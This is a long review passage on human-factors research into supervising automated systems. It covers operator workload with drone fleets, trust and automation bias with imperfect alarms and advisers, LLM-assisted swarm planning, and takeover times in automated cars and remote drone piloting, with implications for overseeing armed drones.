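Estimates of how many machines one person can handle vary widely. Porat and colleagues cite an estimate of four or five vehicles from a 2007 paper by Cummings and colleagues, and one of up to twelve from a paper by Cummings and Guerlain the same year. Both estimates assume that the vehicles largely fly and navigate themselves. Porat and colleagues' own experiments, with similar participants who were all experienced military operators, produced estimates of 15 and 3.

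In the experiment that led to the higher figure, five operators watched for technical faults. At first, each operator had five drones and compared the readings on the screen with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, so a full round took about 25, and the operators said they couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone. The designers then put all the drones on one screen and marked readings outside the normal range. After that, operators spotted most faults in about five seconds, and with further improvements each could supervise 15 to 17 drones.

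Another improvement, graphs of each reading over time, lowered the number again, to about ten drones, because operators spent so much time investigating faults. The graphs helped them find the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average and now nearly always took less than five. A force that judged displays by the number of machines per person would therefore have chosen the one that was worse for diagnosing faults.

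The figure of three comes from operators who had to use the drones' cameras. Ten operators tried to use video from three drones to guard a building with several entrances, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Only three completed the scenarios with some success, and the other seven quit early. The same operators had earlier tracked a single vehicle, and they locked on to it for 42 percent of the time with two drones, compared with 31 percent with one. The second drone helped because it gave them another view of the same target, whereas the three drones in the harder task showed three different scenes.

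Sharing the work among more people also has drawbacks. In a later experiment, Porat and colleagues compared teams of three with single operators who had three drones and extra software tools. The teams missed 1 percent of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while the single operators missed 3 percent. But the teams reported 25 percent of vehicles more than once, compared with 8 percent for the single operators, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of three and a half.

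*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of drones while keeping the task the same. Six experienced pilots wore headsets that displayed a miniature three-dimensional city, in which 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspected buildings. The pilots could fly any one drone by hand while the others carried on by themselves. The experimenters paused each seven-minute mission three times to ask about the drones and the inspection, and the pilots rated their workload from 1 to 10 afterwards.

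| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.17 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.83 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.33 | 32.1 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. Their own figures suggest that the maximum is below ten, because nearly all of the loss in awareness of the drones came between five and ten. Each drone still inspected nearly as many points with ten drones as with five. Output per drone dropped at fifteen, but this is hard to interpret because the site had only 532 points. Fifteen drones covered about 90 percent of them, so they may have had too few points left to inspect.

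The pilots also changed how they worked. With five drones, they stepped in more and tried to improve the plan, but with fifteen they left most decisions to the software and dealt with alerts. One said his priority was then to keep everyone safe. Contributing less to each drone's decisions may be a sensible trade-off for building inspection, but with armed drones it could turn real oversight into nominal oversight while the mission's results kept improving.

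### Learned and language-model assistants

In these experiments, the automation followed rules and algorithms that programmers had written for the task. Newer systems use large language models to interpret instructions and write plans. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one with a simulated swarm of 40 robots at a damaged chemical plant. Formal rules fix the order of tasks, such as rescuing the injured before fighting fires. The language model breaks each task into steps, and a separate scheduler assigns the steps to robots. The operator checks what the robots have detected, chooses between plans and tells robots where to search.

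Eighteen volunteers, only three of them experts, worked both with the system and with fully manual planning. With the system, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and non-experts cut their planning time from 101 to 48 seconds. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fell by 49 percent. The paper's abstract describes this as a 49 percent drop in "physiological stress", but the results section reports an 11.2 percent drop in stress, based on heart rate and sweating.

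The experiment compared the system with manual planning, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the language model. An ordinary automated planner would probably also have saved people work. The system still kept the operator busy. In one 11-minute demonstration, a single operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds.

A supervisor who rarely intervenes may have a good assistant, or may not know enough to see what is wrong with its plan. Experts using the system intervened 1.1 times on average, compared with 0.3 for non-experts, and ended up with better plans. Chen and colleagues attribute the non-experts' low figure to their unfamiliarity with the subject. In a separate test, removing human checks lowered the plans' quality score from 9.8 to 5.9.

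*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one spoken-style instruction into a mission for several drones, but its evaluation used 255 simulated missions and no human participants. The paper presents its claims about operators as hypotheses for a later study. A language model's fluent explanations of its plan could help a supervisor find mistakes or make them easier to miss, and an experiment would need to plant errors in the plans to find out which.

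### From the simulator to the battlefield

Laboratory experiments can isolate causes. In an army, operators with more drones may also have better software, easier missions or more experienced colleagues. Xu and colleagues gave the same pilots the same task with different numbers of drones, and varied the order so that practice would not favour one fleet size. They tested only six pilots, though, so the result roughly indicates where awareness starts to fall but can't show whether the limit is seven drones or nine.

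Even in a laboratory, some comparisons don't isolate a cause. Hart's more attentive participants tended to perform better, but she did not assign participants to pay more or less attention. Ability or conscientiousness may explain both their attention and their performance, so forcing a bored operator to stare at the screen might achieve little.

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the stakes of real operations. Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost points for destroying a cancelled target and competed for a $50 prize, but they knew that no one would die and that nobody was shooting at them. One of Xu and colleagues' pilots distinguished simulation from real operation himself, saying of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator." Fear might make a real operator more careful, or it might make her focus on one threat and neglect the others, so the laboratory figures could be too high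 or too low.

None of these sessions lasted long enough for habits to form. Cummings and Mitchell trained people for up to two hours and tested them for one. Hart's four-hour session was unusually long for a laboratory, but she says real low-workload drone missions last 8 to 12 hours, and crews fly them for months. Over that time, an operator can learn that the software is almost always right and that checking it rarely helps. Experimenters who have only an hour need problems to occur often enough to count. A drone vanished in every clip that Hunt and colleagues showed, so participants always knew there was something to look for.

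## Laboratory experiments on trust and reliance

An operator who uses the same software for months may come to trust it more or less than it deserves. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach her goals when she is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine or acting on its advice. In their account, an operator's beliefs about the machine shape her trust, her trust shapes what she intends to do, and circumstances affect whether she does it. An operator with two seconds to decide may approve a strike proposed by software she distrusts, so her approval alone doesn't show that she trusts it.

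Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the current situation. Overtrust, or trusting a machine more than its abilities warrant, leads people to rely on it when they shouldn't, which is called misuse. Distrust, or trusting it less than its abilities warrant, leads to disuse, in which people reject help that would have been good. Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers.

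An operator can know a machine's average accuracy and still misjudge the machine nearly every time she uses it. Suppose the software in the wooded valley correctly identifies 95 percent of vehicles in the open and 60 percent of those under trees, and she sees equal numbers of each. If she expects it to be right 78 percent of the time everywhere, her estimate matches the average, but she trusts the software too little in the open and too much under the trees. Lee and See would say her trust lacks specificity.

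Trust in a machine can rest on its past performance, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile. For example, someone who knows only the track record of a drone's software has no reason to doubt it until it makes a mistake. If she knows that its makers trained it on desert images, she can doubt it as soon as the drone reaches a forest.

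Choosing naturally suspicious operators might not help catch more automation failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 percent of failures, compared with 19 percent for low scorers. This may be because trusting people adjust better to what a machine can and can't do.

### Alarms that are sometimes wrong

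Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, measured how alarm errors affect the people who depend on the alarms. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated drone. They had to reach targets and report on them, look for small camouflaged objects on the way, and watch gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that sounded at every failure. Two more groups had alarms that were 60 percent reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms for one of these groups and mostly missed failures for the other, and the pilots knew which kind to expect.

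| Alarm | Failures detected when busy | Average response time when busy | Share of looking time spent on the gauges in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 11% |
| Mostly missed failures | 58% | 14.8 s | 19% |

Every group detected every failure in quiet periods. When pilots were busy, those with either of the unreliable alarms did worse than those with no alarm.

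False alarms made pilots slow to respond. Busy pilots in the false-alarm group took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, then spent about seven more checking whether the failure was real. Busy pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges in about four seconds. In the valley, an operator who took 23 seconds to respond to an alert would have two seconds of her 25-second window left.

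Missed failures had a different effect. Pilots answered the alarm promptly when it sounded but didn't trust its silence, so they watched the gauges even more than pilots without an alarm. This didn't help them detect more failures. They also found fewer camouflaged objects, 61 percent compared with 89 percent for pilots without an alarm, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had separated the same two effects in earlier simulations. They call responding to an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance", a narrower use of the word than Lee and See's.

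Designers usually set alarms to give more false alarms than misses, but researchers disagree about whether this is wise. In the 2005 simulation, false alarms harmed the detection of failures more than misses did. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* concludes instead that systems prone to misses do more harm, and that an alarm with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. The time needed to check an alarm may explain part of the disagreement. A driver can dismiss a false collision warning with a glance at the road, but an operator may need 15 seconds to study a shape under trees.

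Wickens and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, say an alarm stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. Bartlett and McCarley's results in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* fit this figure. Aids that were 85 or 96 percent reliable made people better at telling signals from noise, but a 60 percent reliable aid did not. On that evidence, the threshold could lie anywhere between 60 and 85 percent, and there may be no single threshold. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* reports that the reliability an aid needs before it helps varies substantially with the task and the measure of performance. Ratings of trust and workload changed less than performance did, so people may not notice when an aid is making their performance worse.

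A reliability figure also means little unless the reader knows how common the event is. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, software that labels 99 percent of vehicles correctly will raise about ten false alerts for every true one. Its operator would have good reason to respond to alerts slowly, even though the software is far above the 70 percent threshold.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

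Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the resulting errors into omissions, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and commissions, when they follow an incorrect instruction from it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both kinds of error in a flight simulation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), volunteers who had only their instruments missed 3 percent of the critical events. Volunteers who also had a computer aid did far worse on the same events when the aid stayed silent, and worse still when it gave them false information. Their instruments showed what was wrong, so an operator can have the evidence she needs on her screen and still not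 use it.

Other experiments have found both misuse and disuse. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students looked at 226 slides of military training land and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had an aid that was right 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse whatever the aid's reliability, with rates of 27 and 13 percent. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that used similar slides with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. None of these studies tested soldiers as operators, so they don't show how soldiers use such aids.

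Misuse can have a higher rate than disuse and still cause fewer mistakes when most of the aid's advice is right, as in the earlier example of rare errors. If 27 percent is the share of the aid's wrong answers that people accepted, and 13 percent is the share of its right answers that they rejected, an aid that was right on 90 percent of the 226 slides would lead to about 6 mistakes from misuse and 26 from disuse.

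McCarley (2020) measured how much of a good aid's help people waste. The aid had a d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 3, which means that the signals it had to detect differed from background noise by three times the noise's typical spread. An aid like that is right about 93 percent of the time if it leans towards neither answer. Suppose that a person has a d′ of 1.5, enough to be right about 77 percent of the time alone. If her errors were independent of the aid's and she gave each source its proper weight, the two together would reach

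d′ = √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.35

or about 95 percent correct. McCarley's participants came nowhere near this kind of efficiency, although the aid also told them how certain it was. They did about as well as the worst methods of combining evidence that he modelled, and used the aid less efficiently than pairs of people use each other.

The calculation also shows why disuse is hard to reduce without encouraging misuse. The person in the example would gain 16 percentage points by always obeying the aid, and only two more by combining the evidence perfectly. But if she always obeys, she catches none of the aid's errors.

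More automation generally helps while it works but makes failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose that, in every 1,000 decisions, new software prevents 20 routine mistakes but leads operators to miss 3 failures they would otherwise have caught. The software is worth having unless each missed failure does more than about seven times as much harm as a routine mistake. The danger should be greatest when the machine also chooses the action, because an operator who gets a finished proposal may have no alternative ready, while one who gets only a labelled picture still has to work out what to do.

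The first failure after a long run of good advice is the critical moment. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of first failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Wrong advice tests for automation bias, while missing advice tests for complacency, because the operator has to notice that the advice has stopped.

### Threat judgements and a robot that guesses

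In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when a machine of unknown quality contradicts them. Participants saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, then played drone operators. On each of twelve trials, they saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. They never found out whether their answers were right.

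| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students were as likely to defer to a robot on a screen as to one in the room. Online volunteers reversed 67.9 percent of their answers with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. The text box is closer to what a military operator would see.

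Holbrook and colleagues think people might reasonably have concluded that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty, but the extra disagreement was hard to notice. Two independent observers who are each right 72 percent of the time disagree on about five trials in twelve, and the robot disagreed with the students on six in twelve.

Switching to the robot's answer was also reasonable for anyone who thought the robot was better at the task. When two equally good observers disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is equally likely to be right, so a person who believes the other is even slightly better should switch every time. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better without evidence, after it had told them it could be wrong.

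The students were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one. If they had reversed both at the same rate, their accuracy would have dropped to 46 percent instead of 54. The same calculation for the online volunteers gives 45 percent, but their accuracy fell to 41, which is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that the volunteers, too, were less likely to reverse a correct answer. In both groups, the robot was more likely to talk people out of a strike than into one.

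The experiment shows how far people will trust a machine before they know its record. The usual worry about automation bias is how people behave after a machine has given them many correct recommendations, which this experiment can't show.

People may defer less to machines on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a field study that compared a robot adviser with a human one on military dilemmas. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood morality, and none described following it blindly. One wrote that it "only sees the end goal". Most people think they can judge right and wrong better than a computer, but few think they are better at remembering a symbol they saw for less than a second. People's written reasons are also weaker evidence than their behavior.

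### How experience changes trust

When people get feedback, their reliance follows the machine's record much more closely. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments on alarms. People were more likely to obey an alarm without checking when a larger share of the system's alarms were genuine, and more likely to trust its silence when silence was a better sign that all was well. They cross-checked most when the machine performed badly.

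Schuler then had 125 participants search images for threats while also doing a tracking task. As they learned from each result, their behaviour moved towards the strategy that Schuler had calculated to be best. In further experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to focus more on tracking. Skipping a check can therefore be a sensible use of limited attention rather than a sign of misplaced trust. But an operator supervising ten armed drones might also decide that skipping checks on targets is a sensible use of attention.

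Trust may also fall faster than it rises. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a model that allows for this, using data from 51 volunteers. Each volunteer supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for survivors. A wide formation searched faster, and a narrow one was better at confirming that it had found someone. In the simplest version of the model,

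next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c

with one set of values for a, b and c after good performance and another after bad.

In a simple model with invented values, each failure takes away 30 percent of a person's trust, and each success closes a tenth of the gap between her trust and 100. One failure lowers her trust from 80 to 56, and the machine then needs eight successes in a row to bring it back above 80. If the machine fails once in every nine tasks, it is right 89 percent of the time, but her trust averages only about 70, so feedback alone doesn't calibrate it.

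People can also learn to repeat a machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which participants classified ambiguous items, some of them with advice from a system that was consistently wrong about one kind of item. In the third experiment, people who had received the biased advice kept making the system's error after the advice stopped, and they did not improve with further trials. If this happens to drone operators, switching off a faulty aid will not immediately restore their independent judgement.

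### Showing confidence, training with failures and deciding first

One proposed remedy is to show operators how confident the software is, so they know when to check it. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared aids that expressed their judgements as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words. Participants did better with an aid than without one, but used it inefficiently in every format. They did about as well with a plain yes or no as with graded judgements. In Schuler's experiments, people who knew how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who didn't. These experiments give little reason to think that a label such as "88 percent" would stop an operator from approving a bad strike.

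Giving reasons might work better, because an operator can check a reason against the picture. If the software gives launch tubes as its reason, she can look for them. But a plausible reason could also make her more willing to accept a wrong answer.

Training with failures lets operators see the software go wrong before it matters. Schuler's participants adjusted to errors when they got feedback after each trial, so such training should work in principle. But it could also slow operators down. In the drone simulation, busy pilots who had frequent false alarms took almost five times as long to respond as those with a perfect alarm. Training that shows only that the software fails could produce the same general suspicion. Trainers would do better to show when it fails, for example by letting operators compare its results in the open with its results under trees.

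A third possible remedy is to make operators decide before they see the machine's answer, or to show them the answer only if they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. This is the only one of the three remedies with direct evidence of reducing over-reliance, and planning a meal is very different from identifying a target. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying it for life-or-death decisions, but their own participants had already decided before the robot answered, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Deciding first may have helped them a little, but the experiment can't show this because no participant heard the robot's answer before deciding.

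Deciding first also takes time. If it added 3 seconds to each decision in the earlier queueing example, a supervisor of six machines would finish 31 percent of decisions in time, down from 78 percent. A force that wanted operators to decide first would have to give them fewer machines or a longer window.

### Students, volunteers and soldiers

As in the workload experiments, no lives were at stake, and most participants were students or online volunteers. Holbrook and colleagues paid their online volunteers $4.50 each. They say their task bears no resemblance to real military methods of detecting threats, and they call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Participants said they took the task seriously, but the researchers concede that it wasn't particularly stressful.

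More realistic experiments tend to be small. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve American military police soldiers had to tell friendly targets from threats in live-fire scenarios. They wore goggles that dimmed their sight and used an identification aid whose reliability varied. A sample of twelve can reveal a large effect but is too small to measure how soldiers differ from students.

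Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. If drone crews resemble those pilots, experiments with students will understate how often crews accept a machine's bad advice.

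## Experiments on taking back control

An operator who rightly distrusts the machine still has to stop it before the decision window closes. Takeover time runs from a request or need to intervene until the person is in control. In that time, the operator has to notice the alert, look at the right part of the screen, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. She then has to regain steady control. If the operator in the wooded valley diverts the missile, for example, she must also send it towards ground where nobody is standing.

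Most measurements leave out that last step. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, stop timing when the driver of an automated car first brakes, steers or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, want to time the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually define this as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. But a startled driver can pass either threshold without knowing what is wrong.

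### Why people act before they understand

An alarm has a familiar sound and often a practised response, so a person can react to it without knowing what set it off. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding takes longer because the person has to find out what the machine was doing, what has changed and what will happen next. A presentation by the company SA Technologies lists detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system as separate problems. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers braked, which counts as taking over by the usual measure, but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

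Someone who has been doing a task herself already knows most of what she needs to continue it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens to people who have only been watching. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, though this doesn't prove that low awareness caused the delay. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing of information.

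This is a reason to leave part of the work to the operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. In the valley, the operator might identify the vehicle herself while the software flies the drone. She would then notice a mistake sooner, but she could supervise fewer drones.

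### How long drivers take

Automated driving has produced by far the most measurements. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what makes people faster or slower:

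| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free instead of having no other task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

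*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers with more time use it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver was careful. Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should try to give drivers enough time and needn't aim for the shortest possible takeover.

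The averages probably understate how long people take when a machine fails unexpectedly. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of them had practised. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. The experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to the first failure after months of reliable service.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured takeovers without time pressure in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. In a simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their responses were slower and more varied when they had been reading. The prompts came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), so the drivers had good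 reason to expect one. Someone who had been reading for an hour might take even longer.

Stanton asked designers to plan for the full range of drivers instead of the average one. In an experiment by Politis and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers had a 60-second countdown to take over and did so after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, in which most people are near the middle and a few are much slower, one driver in twenty would need more than 37 seconds. A system that allowed only the 20-second average would give a large minority of drivers too little time.

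### How long remote drone pilots take

The evidence closest to military supervision comes from NASA's simulations of drones in civilian airspace. A remote pilot can't see out of a cockpit, so she depends on a traffic display to warn her of other aircraft. Her task is to stay "well clear" of them. She fails if another aircraft is within 450 feet (about 140 metres) of her drone's height and less than about 35 seconds from passing within 4,000 feet (1.2 kilometres) of it. Such failures rarely involve a collision.

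*SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability* (Fern, 2016), a NASA white paper, divides the pilots' response times into two parts. The first runs from the alert to the pilot's first attempt to change the drone's course, and includes noticing, deciding and any call to air traffic control. The second is the time the pilot takes to enter the manoeuvre and send it to the drone. The table gives the range of averages across four display designs.

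| | Urgent warning (25 s or less left) | Earlier alert (25 to 75 s left) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to first action | 3.8–4.8 s | 9.6–20.7 s |
| Entering and sending the manoeuvre | 4.2–6.1 s | 6.3–9.9 s |
| Total | 7.7–10.4 s | 18.3–27.0 s |
| Pilot got approval from air traffic control first | 23% | 65% |

Pilots with more time were slower partly because they consulted someone. Many also used the extra time to test possible manoeuvres before choosing one. Under the urgent warning, pilots acted without most of this consulting and testing.

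Fern's response times end when the pilot sends the command. The radio link adds a delay, which NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) lists separately from response time. As an invented example, suppose the alert takes one second to reach the pilot and her command takes one second to reach the drone. An urgent response would then take between 9.7 and 12.4 seconds, not counting the time the drone needs to turn.

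In a later simulation that Fern describes, some of the other aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the drone and left the pilot at most 10 seconds. Pilots who got an urgent warning responded in 7 seconds on average, compared with 11.6 seconds for those without one. They still came too close in 99 percent of these encounters, because the drone had only about three seconds left to turn. When pilots had 55 seconds, they never came too close, but they had almost no other tasks and could ask a researcher sitting next to them instead of calling a controller on a busy frequency. Fern warns against reading too much into this result.

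Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, appear to analyse the same experiment as the one in the table. The participants were 16 serving American military drone pilots. Warning beyond about 20 seconds made little difference to whether they stayed well clear of other aircraft. They came too close in 36 of 60 encounters with less than 10 seconds of warning, and in 4 of 15 with 10 to 20 seconds. Most of these failures happened because the other aircraft manoeuvred late.

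Sixty percent is still much better than 99 percent. Mueller and colleagues explain that pilots often saw the other aircraft coming and had a manoeuvre ready before the alert. When an alert comes, an operator switching among ten drones usually still has to do most of the looking and understanding that a pilot following the situation has already done.

The display also affected how often pilots came too close to other aircraft. Pilots whose display showed other aircraft but gave no guidance did so in just under 20 percent of encounters, excluding failures beyond their control. This fell to 4 to 6 percent with displays that marked unsafe headings and heights in coloured bands. The software had already worked out which way was safe, so pilots had less to understand and decide.

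*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which describes another NASA simulation, reports that 16 pilots kept a safe distance from other traffic with one, three or five drones, but that their efficiency on the mission fell drastically as the number of drones rose. They seem to have put safety ahead of the mission. With armed drones, judging targets is part of the mission, so that judgment might suffer.

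Air forces also want pilots to direct uncrewed wingmen, drones that fly with a piloted aircraft. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* measured how quickly pilots controlling several drones shifted their gaze when asked where the drones were. The experiment covers only the second step of a handover, looking in the right place.

### What a person can do in 5, 15 or 60 seconds

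These experiments give a rough idea of what a person can do in the time available for a decision, though none of them involved a decision to use a weapon.

Five seconds gives an operator enough time for a reflex stop. Drivers in highly urgent situations took over in 2.25 seconds on average, but remote pilots needed about four seconds just to begin responding to an urgent warning. The operator must have a single control within reach, and stopping must be safe even if the alarm is false, because she has no time to check it. The hypothetical two-second radio delay leaves her only three seconds.

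In 15 seconds, an operator can check one fact, such as whether a marker for friendly troops lies next to the target, if she knows in advance what to look for and the evidence is already on her screen. The remote pilots' urgent responses would fit within that time, leaving about five to seven seconds for the link and the machine. But those figures are averages, so some responses would be too late. In the earlier alarm experiment, the pilots with frequent false alarms took 23 seconds when busy, which would be far too slow.

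Sixty seconds is enough to judge a simple situation. Remote pilots with an earlier alert took 18 to 27 seconds and in most encounters got a controller's approval as well. But they were solving a geometric problem with only a few relevant facts. A minute may well be too short to decide whether the people beside a truck are soldiers or farmers, because an operator may need to get a second drone's view, call troops nearby, or wait to see what the people do.

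The operator has the whole window only if she is free when it opens. If each judgement takes 25 seconds and each drone requires one a minute, two drones keep her busy 83 percent of the time. A force can't give her ten drones that need judgements that often and still expect considered ones.

### Earlier warnings

An earlier warning gives the person more time to take control, but a very early one can seem like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that most recommended warning times for drivers ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommendations allowed 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds as a buffer. Researchers have often used 7 seconds, although some report that drivers still have poor situation awareness with that much time.

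A warning also works better if it shows people how much time they have. In an earlier NASA simulation, pilots got the same alert whether they had over a minute left or almost none. With less than 15 seconds left, they waited for a controller's approval in 47 percent of encounters. In a later simulation with separate early and urgent alerts, that fell to 20 percent. Slow responses caused roughly three quarters of the pilots' failures in the earlier simulation but 13 percent in the later one. The displays also differed, so the alerts may not explain all of the improvement. However, *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems* found that lowering the urgency of the first, precautionary alert changed neither response times nor the chance of coming too close to another aircraft.

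Early warnings depend on sensors with enough range. NASA (2020) recommended a minimum range of 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) for small drones' sensors, after finding that shorter ranges gave pilots less warning and made them perform worse. Some cars give drivers far too little warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Even the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review was longer, at 0.69 seconds. A driver who relied on those requests would be nominally in charge but unable to keep the car in its lane.

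Designers can also speed up the person's own steps. In the earlier NASA simulation, displays that loaded a suggested manoeuvre into the controls cut the time for entering it from about 8 or 9 seconds to 2 or 3. But the pilot then mostly approves the software's choice, which makes automation bias more likely.

### Safe defaults and gradual transfer

A machine that asks a person to take over needs a fallback in case nobody responds. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers were allowed to sleep. The car then gave them 30 seconds to take over, sounding a tone every five seconds and finally a continuous one, and stopped if they had not done so. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites researchers who would stop the car without first asking the driver to take over, because drivers in some situations can hardly ever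 regain steady control.

The equivalent for a drone that has not yet fired is to hold fire. Under management by consent, a drone already does this when the link breaks, but under management by exception a broken link has the same effect as approval. A missile in flight can't stop, but it could turn towards empty ground chosen before launch unless the operator reconfirms the target.

A gun that defends a base has no harmless default because people may die if it doesn't fire. So the commander has to choose the default before the attack, for example by letting the gun fire on its own at rockets but never at anything that might be an aircraft.

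Control can also pass to the person in stages. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two groups of researchers who recommend making requests in several steps. A drone might first prompt the operator to look, then show her what has changed, and only then request a decision. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, but nobody has established how large that buffer should be for a given driver and situation. Any gradual transfer also uses up part of the decision window, so it suits a drone that can circle while the operator catches up better than a gun with four seconds to fire. When the machine can wait, slowing it down will often improve oversight more than rushing the operator.

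### From cars to armed drones

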